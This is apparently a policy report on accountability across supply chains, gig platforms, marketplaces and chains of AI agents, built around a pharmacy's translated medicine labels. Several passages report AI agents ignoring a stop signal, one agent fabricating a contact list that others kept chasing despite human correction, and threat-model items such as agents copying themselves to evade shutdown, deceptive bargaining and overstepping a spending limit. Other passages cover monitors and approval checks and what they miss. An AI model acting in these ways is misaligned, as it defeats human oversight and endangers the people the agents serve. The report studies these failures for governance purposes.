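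### Auditors whom the plant cannot choose

An audit is less useful if the auditor depends on the audited firm for its next job. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. The two-year trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system:

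- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut theirs the most.

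Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence alone doesn't explain their less honest reports under the old one. Since the researchers changed several things together, the trial cannot show that random assignment would work without the repeat measurements or the better pay. The trial also took place where a regulator could punish polluters, and more honest reports might change little if no one acted on them.

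The trial is still the strongest evidence because it compared similar plants at the same time and measured pollution as well as paperwork. A group of pharmacies could copy the method by paying into a fund that assigns testers to their vendors and rechecks a sample of labels. Vendors then couldn't shop around for a lenient tester.

### Making the main contractor pay unpaid wages

Some laws make a firm higher up the chain pay workers whose own employer does not. In Germany, a main contractor can owe the minimum wage to employees of its subcontractors at any level, however carefully it chose them. In California, the main contractor on a private building project has been liable since 2018 for wages that subcontractors at any level fail to pay. A 2014 European Union directive gives construction workers posted temporarily to another member state a claim against the firm directly above their employer,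 but it lets member states excuse a contractor that took reasonable care.

These claims are simple because no one has to work out who made the first mistake. A worker shows the hours worked and the wages unpaid. The main contractor then has a reason to ask for payroll records, withhold some of the subcontractor's money, or choose a different subcontractor. There are few good measurements of how much such laws reduce non-payment. The approach would be harder to apply to a wrong medicine label, since the patient would still have to prove that the label caused the injury and how much harm it did.

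### Supply-chain due diligence laws

Other laws require large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and try to prevent them. This duty, usually called due diligence, does not require them to succeed.

| | France | Germany | EU directive after its 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | At least 1,000 employees in Germany, with large cuts planned | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
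| Main duty | Publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" | Assess and reduce risks at the company and its direct suppliers, and at others if there are specific signs of abuse | Identify the general areas of greatest risk, then examine those in depth |
| Claims for compensation | Possible if a breach caused the harm | No separate right to claim | Left to national law |
| Largest fine | None, but courts can order compliance | 2% of turnover for large companies | 3% of worldwide turnover |
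| Start | 2017 | 2023 | July 2029 |

Courts have enforced the French law. In 2023, for example, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, including its checks on subcontractors.

Enforcement has been weaker in Germany. The regulator had imposed no fines by autumn 2025, according to Mondaq's *German Government Follows Up On Promise To Change German Supply Chain Act*. In September 2025, the economics ministry told it to pursue only "serious" violations, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). In July 2026, the governing coalition agreed to limit the supply chain law to a small number of large companies. The headline of van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026) gives the number as about 150. Grabosch (2026), in a legal opinion for a group that campaigns for the law, estimated that adopting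 the EU's thresholds would leave 276 of roughly 5,000 companies covered.

Supporters and critics both point to effects in the law's first years. *‘Effective’ German supply chain law under threat from new proposals* (Singsit, 2026) describes a report by the charities Germanwatch and Misereor, which consider the law effective and cite truck drivers who used it to pursue unpaid wages. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* reports that German imports of goods from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, and warns that companies may leave countries where suppliers are hard to check. Neither the drivers' cases nor the fall in imports isolates the law's effect. The drivers might have won without it, and energy prices and a weak German economy also affected imports in 2023.

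The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before it had applied to anyone. The revision raised the size thresholds, which had been 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. A company now starts with information reasonably available to it, generally without asking its suppliers. It can request information from them later if it finds a serious risk. If it follows these steps and still misses an abuse, it faces no penalty under the directive. A company could therefore comply without learning about a factory several levels down its supply chain.

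The revision also removed the EU's own rule on when a company must compensate victims. Even that rule excluded harm caused solely by a business partner, according to EAPIL's *EP’s First Reading on the Proposal* (2025). Victims must still receive full compensation if national law holds a company liable, and in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026), Rühl urges member states to create such liability.

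The directive may change again before 2029. According to *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (Abdulla, 2026), the United States wants the EU to limit the directive to companies operating in the EU. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) points out that new Chinese rules restrict the supply-chain information companies would need to comply with the directive.

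### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Price pressure will probably affect AI vendors too, perhaps more strongly, because a clothing brand may renegotiate prices every season, while an agent can ask for new bids on every label. The lower levels of the chain are also likely to stay hidden, just as some brands did not know that factories in Rana Plaza were supplying them.

Records of AI agents' work could be much better than factory records, because software can store everything an agent receives and produces at little cost, while no factory writes down every decision its workers make. If the firms keep and share those records, investigators would not have to search rubble for labels. Better records may not prevent harm, though. BP received data from the Deepwater Horizon rig while there was still time to act, and the blowout still happened.

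Inspection is harder to apply to AI agents because they can contract so quickly. The Accord's engineers could visit a factory, order repairs and come back months later because the brands kept buying from the same factories. An agent may find a supplier, use it once and finish the job within seconds. Someone therefore has to inspect suppliers before agents can hire them, for example by keeping a list of approved vendors, or build automatic checks into each handoff. Holding the firm at the top liable depends less on speed, provided the injured person can identify that firm.

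Copies of one model also share faults in a way that buildings usually do not, so assigning auditors at random would not help much if they all tested labels with the same model as the vendors. But a developer that finds such a fault can fix it in every copy it hosts at once, whereas the factories in Bangladesh had to install fire doors one building at a time.

Factory workers also have a personal reason to object to danger, which is why the Accord protected their right to refuse dangerous work. An AI agent is not at risk from a wrong label and may carry on unless its developer has programmed it to stop. Even then, the other agents in the chain have to obey the stop, and in the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues the "BLOCK" was ignored.

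## What the law of gig platforms and online marketplaces shows

A clothing brand influences its suppliers mainly through prices and deadlines. A ride-hailing company can direct each job as it happens, because its app picks the driver, sets the fare and collects the money. Its contracts may still describe it as only an intermediary between drivers and passengers. A firm whose orchestrator picks agents from an online marketplace could make the same claim. In disputes over workers, courts have often looked at who controls the work, whatever the contract says, but they disagree about whether control is enough to make a marketplace liable for defective goods.

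### Uber's contracts and Uber's control

The UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021) concerned two London drivers who claimed the minimum wage and paid leave. Uber argued that each ride was a contract between the driver and the passenger, and that its London subsidiary was only the driver's booking agent. On this account, Uber collected the fare on the driver's behalf and kept 20% as a fee for its technology and other services.

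The court unanimously disagreed. It refused to treat the written agreements as the starting point, because employment law exists to protect people who have little say over their pay and conditions, and employers cannot contract out of it. The court relied instead on five facts about how the work was done:

- Uber set the fare, and drivers could not charge more.
- Uber wrote the terms, and drivers had no say in them.
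- Uber logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined or cancelled too many trips.
- Passengers rated drivers, and Uber eventually dropped those whose average stayed too low.
- Uber kept contact between drivers and passengers to a minimum, so drivers could not build up customers of their own.

Drivers chose their own hours, but in practice they could earn more only by working longer. The court held that they were "workers", a category in UK law that includes some self-employed people. Their working time included any period when they were logged in, willing to accept trips, and in the area where they were licensed.

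The same court ruled in 2023 against a union that wanted to bargain for Deliveroo's couriers, largely because the couriers were free to send someone else to make a delivery in their place. A platform can therefore owe less to people who are allowed to pass the work on.

The reasoning in Uber's case does not transfer directly to AI vendors, because Vendor A is a company and a court would normally start with Vendor A's contract with the pharmacy. But the five facts usefully describe how software can exercise control without a manager giving orders.

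### California's test and the vote that limited it

California made it harder for companies to call someone an independent contractor, and then its voters made an exception for drivers. Liu (2024), in *Castellanos v. State of California*, the state Supreme Court's ruling on that exception, describes how this happened. A 2019 law, Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), adopted the "ABC test", under which a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves three things:

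- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

In the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *ABC Test*, a shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak satisfies part B, but a bakery that regularly hires people to decorate its custom cakes does not. Part C requires the worker's business to exist already, and a contract that calls the worker independent is not enough.

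Part B is hard for a ride-hailing company to satisfy because it doesn't depend on control. Carrying passengers looks like the company's usual business however much freedom its drivers have. In October 2020, an appeal court applying AB 5 barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as contractors.

The next month, 58.6% of voters approved Proposition 22, which the companies had spent roughly $200 million promoting. It makes app-based drivers independent contractors if the company does not set their hours, require them to accept particular jobs, stop them from working for rival apps between jobs, or bar them from other lawful work. These conditions do not cover setting the fare or dropping drivers with low ratings, both of which counted against Uber in London.

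In return, drivers get guaranteed minimum pay, accident insurance and, for some, a health care subsidy. The National Employment Law Project (2024), which campaigns for workers, argued in a brief to the court that the guaranteed pay is below the minimum wage and that most drivers cannot get the subsidy. The court upheld the measure's classification of drivers in July 2024, but ruled only that voters had the power to pass a law affecting workers' compensation.

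Proposition 22 also states that a driver who meets its conditions is not the company's "agent". This could make it harder for a pedestrian the driver injures to claim from the company, since clients are usually not liable for harm their contractors cause. The accident insurance included in the measure may partly make up for this.

California also exempts genuine contracts between businesses from the ABC test. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, an older test applies instead if the contract meets a list of criteria, including that the supplier is free from the customer's control. The pharmacy could probably use this exemption for vendor A.

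### A subcontractor between the platform and the worker

A company can also distance itself from workers who are clearly employees by having another firm employ them. Drivers in Amazon uniforms deliver many of Amazon's parcels in Amazon trucks, but small delivery companies employ the drivers. Unions argue that Amazon is a joint employer, meaning that it shares the delivery company's duties as an employer, including the duty to bargain.

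In 2024, a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American law on unions, found merit in this argument for drivers in Palmdale, California. The same year, a federal court in Texas struck down a broad rule on joint employment. That left in place a 2020 rule under which a company generally counts as a joint employer only if it exercises substantial, direct and immediate control over the workers' terms. By September 2026, the board no longer disputed Amazon's position that the drivers do not work for the company, according to *How Jeff Bezos’s Surrender to Trump Freed Him to Dodge Labor Laws* (Noah, 2026), an article critical of both Amazon and the board.

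The Teamsters union has since concentrated on New York, according to Law360's *NYC In Spotlight Of Teamsters Latest Amazon Push*. The Delivery Protection Act, a proposed city law, had not been enacted by late November. The World Socialist Web Site's *DSA and union leaders push bill to recognize Amazon delivery drivers* (2026) argues that even the original version, which would license delivery depots and require safety training, would leave Amazon in control of the pace of work.

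Germany's experience suggests that enforcing employment law can lengthen a chain of contractors. *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices in Germany’s Location-Based Platforms* (2026), by researchers at Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions on platforms, explains that companies risked penalties if they treated couriers as self-employed, and that using subcontractors reduced this risk and cost less than employing couriers directly. Uber Eats has used only subcontractors since it entered Germany in 2021. Wolt replaced its own couriers with subcontracted ones, and Lieferando began to do so in 2025. Only Flink still employed all its couriers.

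Subcontractors often pass the work to further subcontractors, but the app still assigns tasks and tracks performance. Fairwork found couriers who earned less than the minimum wage, worked up to 15 hours a day, or did not know which company employed them. Some subcontractors declared only a small part-time job to the authorities and paid the rest in cash. These findings show where problems occur but do not measure how much worse subcontracted work is than direct employment.

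### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers both false self-employment and subcontracting. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law still defines what counts as direction and control, and the presumption does not automatically apply to tax, criminal or social security cases.

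Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Malta and Cyprus already gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Just before the deadline, eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the process to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

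Article 3 covers "intermediaries", which include every company in a subcontracting chain between the platform and the worker. People who work through an intermediary must have the same protection under the directive as those who deal with the platform directly. States must create mechanisms to ensure this, including joint and several liability "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves them a lot of discretion.

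The directive also requires platforms to tell authorities and workers' representatives which intermediaries they use, but only those with which they have a contract. A platform would not have to name a subcontractor's subcontractor, so the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described would remain. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence only if the platform controls it.

The Fairwork researchers doubt that joint liability would be enough in Germany, because workers would still have to report violations and inspectors would need the resources to follow up. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports requiring food delivery platforms to employ couriers directly, as the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has proposed. Germany imposed a similar ban on subcontracting in its meat industry in 2020. A ban makes it clear who the employer is,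 but it also rules out subcontractors that treat workers well.

The directive gives workers rights against automated decisions too. Only a human may decide to suspend someone's account or end their contract. The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Staff who oversee automated decisions need the training and authority to overrule them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

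There is some evidence that automated decisions need review. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. These rights protect people who work through platforms, but not a patient who receives a wrong label or a software vendor that an orchestrator stops using.

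### Marketplaces and defective goods

Marketplaces have used a similar argument when goods injure buyers. The plaintiff in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) had bought a replacement laptop battery from an outside seller on Amazon. It exploded several months later and badly burned her. The seller, a company in Hong Kong, did not appear in court. Amazon argued that it had provided a service to the seller and had never owned the battery.

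A California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable anyway. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. It had also set the terms of the listing, limited the seller's contact with the customer, and required the seller to cover Amazon's losses. The court added that a marketplace may be the only company in the chain that an injured customer can reach. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court extended strict liability to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly to the buyer. *Loomis* matters for AI services because a marketplace for agents doesn't store or ship goods either.

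Courts elsewhere have read their states' laws differently. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had stored and shipped for a seller in China. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a "seller" under Texas law because it had never held title to the remote control. In 2020, Ohio's Supreme Court also ruled for Amazon in the case of a teenager who died after taking caffeine powder that a vendor sold on the site and shipped directly.

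An ownership test would work badly for AI services. When a customer uses software on a vendor's servers, ownership usually doesn't pass to anyone, so the test could excuse the vendor as well as the marketplace. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the test is instead whether an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product. A phone assistant that orders work under its own brand might meet that test even if an outside vendor does it.

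American safety regulators have taken a similar view to the California courts. In July 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 items that it had stored and shipped for other sellers. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm and hairdryers without protection against electric shock. The law exempts companies that only store or transport goods, but the commission found that Amazon did more. In January 2025, it finalised an order requiring Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued in March 2025, arguing that the exemption applies and that the commission's structure is unconstitutional. The case is about recalls, so a ruling against Amazon would not by itself entitle an injured customer to compensation.

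### An orchestrator that picks agents from a marketplace

Suppose the pharmacy's agent finds vendors A and B through an online marketplace. The marketplace could be a simple directory, or it could manage each job much as Uber manages a ride.

| Fact | Directory | Managed marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Each vendor sets its own price | The marketplace sets the price |
| Ranking | The pharmacy's agent searches and chooses | The marketplace ranks vendors or assigns one |
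| Control | Vendors use their own terms and methods | The marketplace writes the terms and drops vendors with low ratings |
| Payment | The pharmacy pays the vendor | The marketplace collects the money and keeps a share |
| Contact | The pharmacy knows who the vendor is | The marketplace hides the vendor's identity |

On these facts, the managed marketplace resembles Uber in London and Amazon in California, while the directory is closer to a noticeboard. Ranking alone is weak evidence that a marketplace takes part in the sales, because a search engine also ranks companies without doing so. The evidence is stronger if the marketplace also sets the price and the pharmacy's agent always accepts the top result, because the pharmacy has then, in practice, left the choice of vendor to the marketplace.

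The pharmacy also had some control, because its agent set the format of the request, but it did not control how the vendors' agents did the work. The facts therefore suggest that different firms are responsible for different mistakes, whereas a dispute over employment status usually needs only one answer.

Legal tests based on control may also make a marketplace that checks its vendors more likely to be liable than one that does nothing, because inspecting vendors, requiring them to run tests and removing careless ones are all forms of control. Companies can also adapt to a list of conditions if it leaves them the powers they value most. Proposition 22 lets a company give up control over drivers' hours and keep control over fares. A marketplace could similarly stop checking its vendors' work but still set their prices, which would be the worst combination for the patient. A law could avoid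 this by basing liability on pricing and payment, or by counting proper checks in the marketplace's favour.

### When an agent hires a person

AI agents can also hire people through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, for tasks such as collecting a parcel or taking a photograph. There is little reliable evidence about how many of these jobs people have done, but existing law suggests who the employer might be.

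Suppose the pharmacy's agent uses such a site to hire someone who reads the patient's language to check labels. Because the agent is not a legal person, only the pharmacy or the website could be the employer. In California, the pharmacy would probably fail part B of the ABC test if it hired checkers regularly, because checking labels looks like part of a pharmacy's usual business. A British court would ask who set the pay, gave the instructions and could refuse the checker further work. If that was the pharmacy's agent, the evidence would point to the pharmacy as the employer, even if no manager knew the checker existed.

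The EU directive fits this case less well. Its presumption applies between a worker and a "digital labour platform", a business that organises people's work and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. A site that only lists people and passes on payments may not organise their work. The pharmacy organises the checker's work, but it sells medicines and doesn't provide a service of organising work for others. The checker might then have to rely on ordinary national employment law. The directive requires states to make clear who has the employer's duties once there is an employment relationship. But the checker would still have to establish that relationship, perhaps after dealing only with an agent.

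### What these duties cost

Companies object that such duties raise prices and reduce flexible work. The decision on Uber's drivers shows why the duties might have these effects. If an employer has to pay people for time spent waiting, it has a reason to limit how many log in, and when.

Many drivers value choosing their hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2019) estimated from Uber's records that drivers gained more than twice as much from its flexible hours as they would have from less flexible work. One of the researchers worked for Uber. The estimate also compares flexible hours with fixed ones, and employers can let employees work flexible hours too.

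Palagashvili and colleagues (2024), at the free-market Mercatus Center, found that self-employment fell by 10.5% and total employment by 4.4% in occupations affected by AB 5. If AB 5 had only turned contractors into employees, total employment would not have fallen. But the law took effect about two months before the pandemic, which makes its effect hard to separate from the pandemic's.

Higher pay per job does not always raise earnings either. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied a minimum rate for delivery jobs in Seattle. Couriers earned more per delivery, but tips fell and the most active couriers got fewer jobs, so their monthly earnings did not change.

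Uber, however, stayed in Britain after it lost. In March 2021, it announced that more than 70,000 drivers would get holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage, although it counted working time only from when a driver accepted a trip. The lack of such duties also costs workers and the public money. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, and a European Commission estimate that states lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions.

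The argument about flexible hours is weak for AI agents, because software loses nothing by waiting for work, but the argument about cost still applies. A marketplace that had to pay for the harm its vendors cause would raise its fees, demand safer software or remove the riskiest vendors. Some good small vendors might also lose access because they could not afford the safety checks.

Amazon has already moved partly in this direction. In 2021, it said it would pay valid injury and damage claims of up to $1,000 when a third-party seller's product was defective, and it enforced a requirement that sellers above a certain size carry liability insurance. $1,000 would cover very little of the patient's loss, but the required insurance could help with the rest if it covered mistakes by AI.

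## Human oversight of work spread over many firms

The EU's rules on platform work require that staff who oversee automated decisions have the authority to overrule them. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough for the people responsible to interpret it and intervene. To do this, reviewers need the authority to stop the work, but they also need to see it, understand it, and have time to act. If any of these is missing, approval becomes a formality, and all four are harder to provide when work is split between companies.

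### What the pharmacist would need

The pharmacist who approves the labels sees a finished batch on a screen. If the pharmacy did all the work itself, its software could show each prescription next to the extracted text and the translation. When outside vendors do the work, the software can still show what each one returned, but not how the vendor's agent produced it or whether another firm helped.

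The developer of the shared model may not see much more than any one firm does, even if every request in the chain passes through its servers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into one session of work. Steps that each look acceptable can therefore cause harm together without any single supplier seeing all of them.

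Showing a label to a pharmacist who cannot read its language does little good. Even a reviewer who knows the language may not understand how the label was produced, because the agents' reasoning is spread over several handoffs and no single log contains all of it. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers' understanding by giving them finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who fails the test on work done inside one firm can ask for the missing logs, but the pharmacist may be unable to get vendor A's logs.

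Time is easier to measure. Suppose the batch has 200 labels and the pharmacist has 40 minutes, or 12 seconds per label. If a proper check takes a minute, the pharmacist can check only 40 labels, and a random 40 would have a one-in-five chance of including the wrong one. But if software selects the 30 labels for medicines that are most dangerous at the wrong frequency, the pharmacist can check all of them properly. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of sorting and a limit on each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the limit, the firm has to slow the agents or add reviewers. The pharmacy can do this with its own queue, but not with work that one vendor's agent sends directly to another's.

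The pharmacist can refuse to hand over a label, but cannot make vendor A fix its agent or stop the agent from dropping "weekly" from another pharmacy's prescriptions. Correcting an agent also does not always stop it. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file for the list, which other agents took as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, until someone ended the search.

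### How people supervise agents in practice

The best evidence on supervision comes from programming, where one person usually watches one agent on their own computer. These are easier conditions than the pharmacist's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. Users may also have stronger opinions about plans.

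An experiment in the same article tests carelessness more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share who did was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". But part of the drop may occur because people who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

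The testers blocked 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with the automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, their low rate suggests that a pharmacist looking for one wrong word could easily miss it.

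People who approve fewer steps may still be supervising. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight, though. Users interrupted to add technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

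*SWE-chat* (2026), which independently collected real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. Claude Code asked for clarification less often, in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the agent stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, so a firm should not count on an agent to raise its own doubts. Users most often objected after a turn had finished. A programmer can usually still change code at that point, before anyone relies on it, but correcting a medicine label is too late once the patient has taken the tablets.

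Harder work also seems to get less human supervision. When agents built by Anthropic's business customers worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Claude made these classifications from single actions, so it could have missed later reviews.

These approval and interruption rates don't measure whether reviewers make good decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent whose approvals are a formality is more autonomous than its owner's policy states. It proposes recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject work, and testing them with harmless errors that software blocks before they take effect. The pharmacy could put ten wrong labels into the queue each month. If the pharmacist caught only two, the pharmacy would know that its approval step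 gave patients little protection.

### The moral crumple zone

The pharmacist's name would still be on the approval. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even though they barely controlled it, and this protects the system and the companies behind it. In the Zurich experiments on delegation, people likewise mostly punished whoever had made the final choice. The pharmacist makes the last decision in the chain and is the easiest person in it for a patient or a regulator to find.

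Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, looked at how workers experience this. They interviewed 16 people in the United States, in healthcare, finance and management, who had regularly used a workplace AI system for at least three months. They distinguish three roles for the AI:

| Role of the AI | Example | Position of the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software that flags possible findings on a scan | A radiologist makes the final decision and answers for it |
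| Arbiter | Software that approves or refuses loans | A banker has to explain a decision that the system made |
| Manager | Software that schedules shifts | Staff are expected to follow the schedule |

In the second and third roles, workers answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry". Bankers in the study needed reasons and alternatives to pass on to customers. The study shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. It is small, nearly every role corresponds to a single sector, and the researchers did not interview the managers who bought the systems.

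The pharmacy's agent is formally an assistant, because the pharmacist makes the final decision. But a pharmacist who cannot read a label has no real basis for rejecting it, and so is closer to the banker's position.

Naming a responsible person is nevertheless standard advice. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). The article on the panel recommends naming a human accountable for every decision, and also governing the whole system, including its developers and the enterprise that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than sharing responsibility, so firms may do only the first. The panel's vote reflects opinions about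 a strongly worded statement and does not show which arrangements work.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that companies market systems as autonomous while people behind the scenes still correct them, and that these workers may then face liability. Naming a person to oversee the work can be useful if the firm also gives that person the necessary information, time and authority, but otherwise the firm has mainly chosen in advance whom to blame.

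### Three tiers of governance

How much of this a firm can provide depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that all the agents share. The pharmacy would be in the first tier if it ran every agent itself, in the second if it hired vendors through a marketplace with common rules, and in the third if its agent used whatever services it found on the open web. Each tier also has the problems of the tiers before it.

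| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share agreed rules | Open environment with no central authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures it adds | Misread handoffs, spreading errors, false agreement between agents, leaked data, overloaded reviewers | Fields that mean different things to different firms, deceptive bargaining, price collusion, unauthorised deals | One party posing as many, agents gaining control of shared registries, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, messages people cannot read |
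| Controls | Fixed formats for handoffs, workload limits, power to stop and undo actions, tests of reviewers | Shared definitions, identities and logs, cooling-off periods, monitoring of all participants together | Treating every other agent as untrusted, narrow permissions, spending limits, voluntary identity standards |
| Who can apply them | The organisation | Each firm for its own agents, and the platform or the parties to the agreement for the rest | Each firm for its own agents, while the rest needs collective action |
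| Open problems | Testing a whole system, approving agents with open-ended tasks, keeping their reasoning readable, sharing data on failures | Incompatible standards, no realistic place to test different firms' agents together | No trusted issuer of identities, no way to halt a failure across platforms, reputation scores that are easy to fake |

In the first tier, the organisation can fix most failures but might not do so. For example, stopping an orchestrator can leave the agents it started still running. The organisation can prevent this by having the orchestrator pass on the stop signal and by giving every agent a time limit.

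In the second tier, a firm can lose control of a decision it has every right to change. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer cannot cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A final confirmation or a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to act.

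A supervisor who watches only one firm's agents cannot see some of the failures in this tier. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms did not need to communicate, because each could react to the others' prices. Each firm profited from the result, so it had little reason to look for a problem. The customers needed someone who could watch all the stations at once and had the power to intervene.

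In the third tier, it may be impossible to find out whom an agent works for. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues certificates to websites, helped close a similar gap in web security, but no comparable issuer exists for agents. A firm can avoid many of these risks by keeping its agents out of open environments or giving them very narrow tasks. But it may enter a higher tier without noticing, because a customer service system designed for people becomes part of a larger system of agents once customers send their own agents.

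The framework is most useful for showing a firm which controls it cannot provide alone. It is less useful for choosing between controls, because Reid and colleagues list options without measuring how well each works. Several third-tier failures are also still theoretical or known mainly from simulations.

### Could software supervise the chain better than people?

A firm cannot watch every decision its human subcontractors make. Agents can record every message and action, and a monitoring program can check the whole record, so chains of agents could be easier to supervise than chains of people. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check worked equally well however long the session lasted. Automated checks can also save people's attention. The software company Cursor reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted in only about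 7% of chats that use the reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A monitor still needs the right information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two harmful commands that Anthropic's automated check allowed. One deployed a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. The user had asked for each exact command, and the text of the commands did not reveal the damage. The researchers ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and gave an AI approver a short report of what had changed. The report was typically 0.9 kilobytes, compared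 with 62.5 for the raw trace, and contained enough evidence to block both commands. Such short reports could also help human reviewers who have little time.

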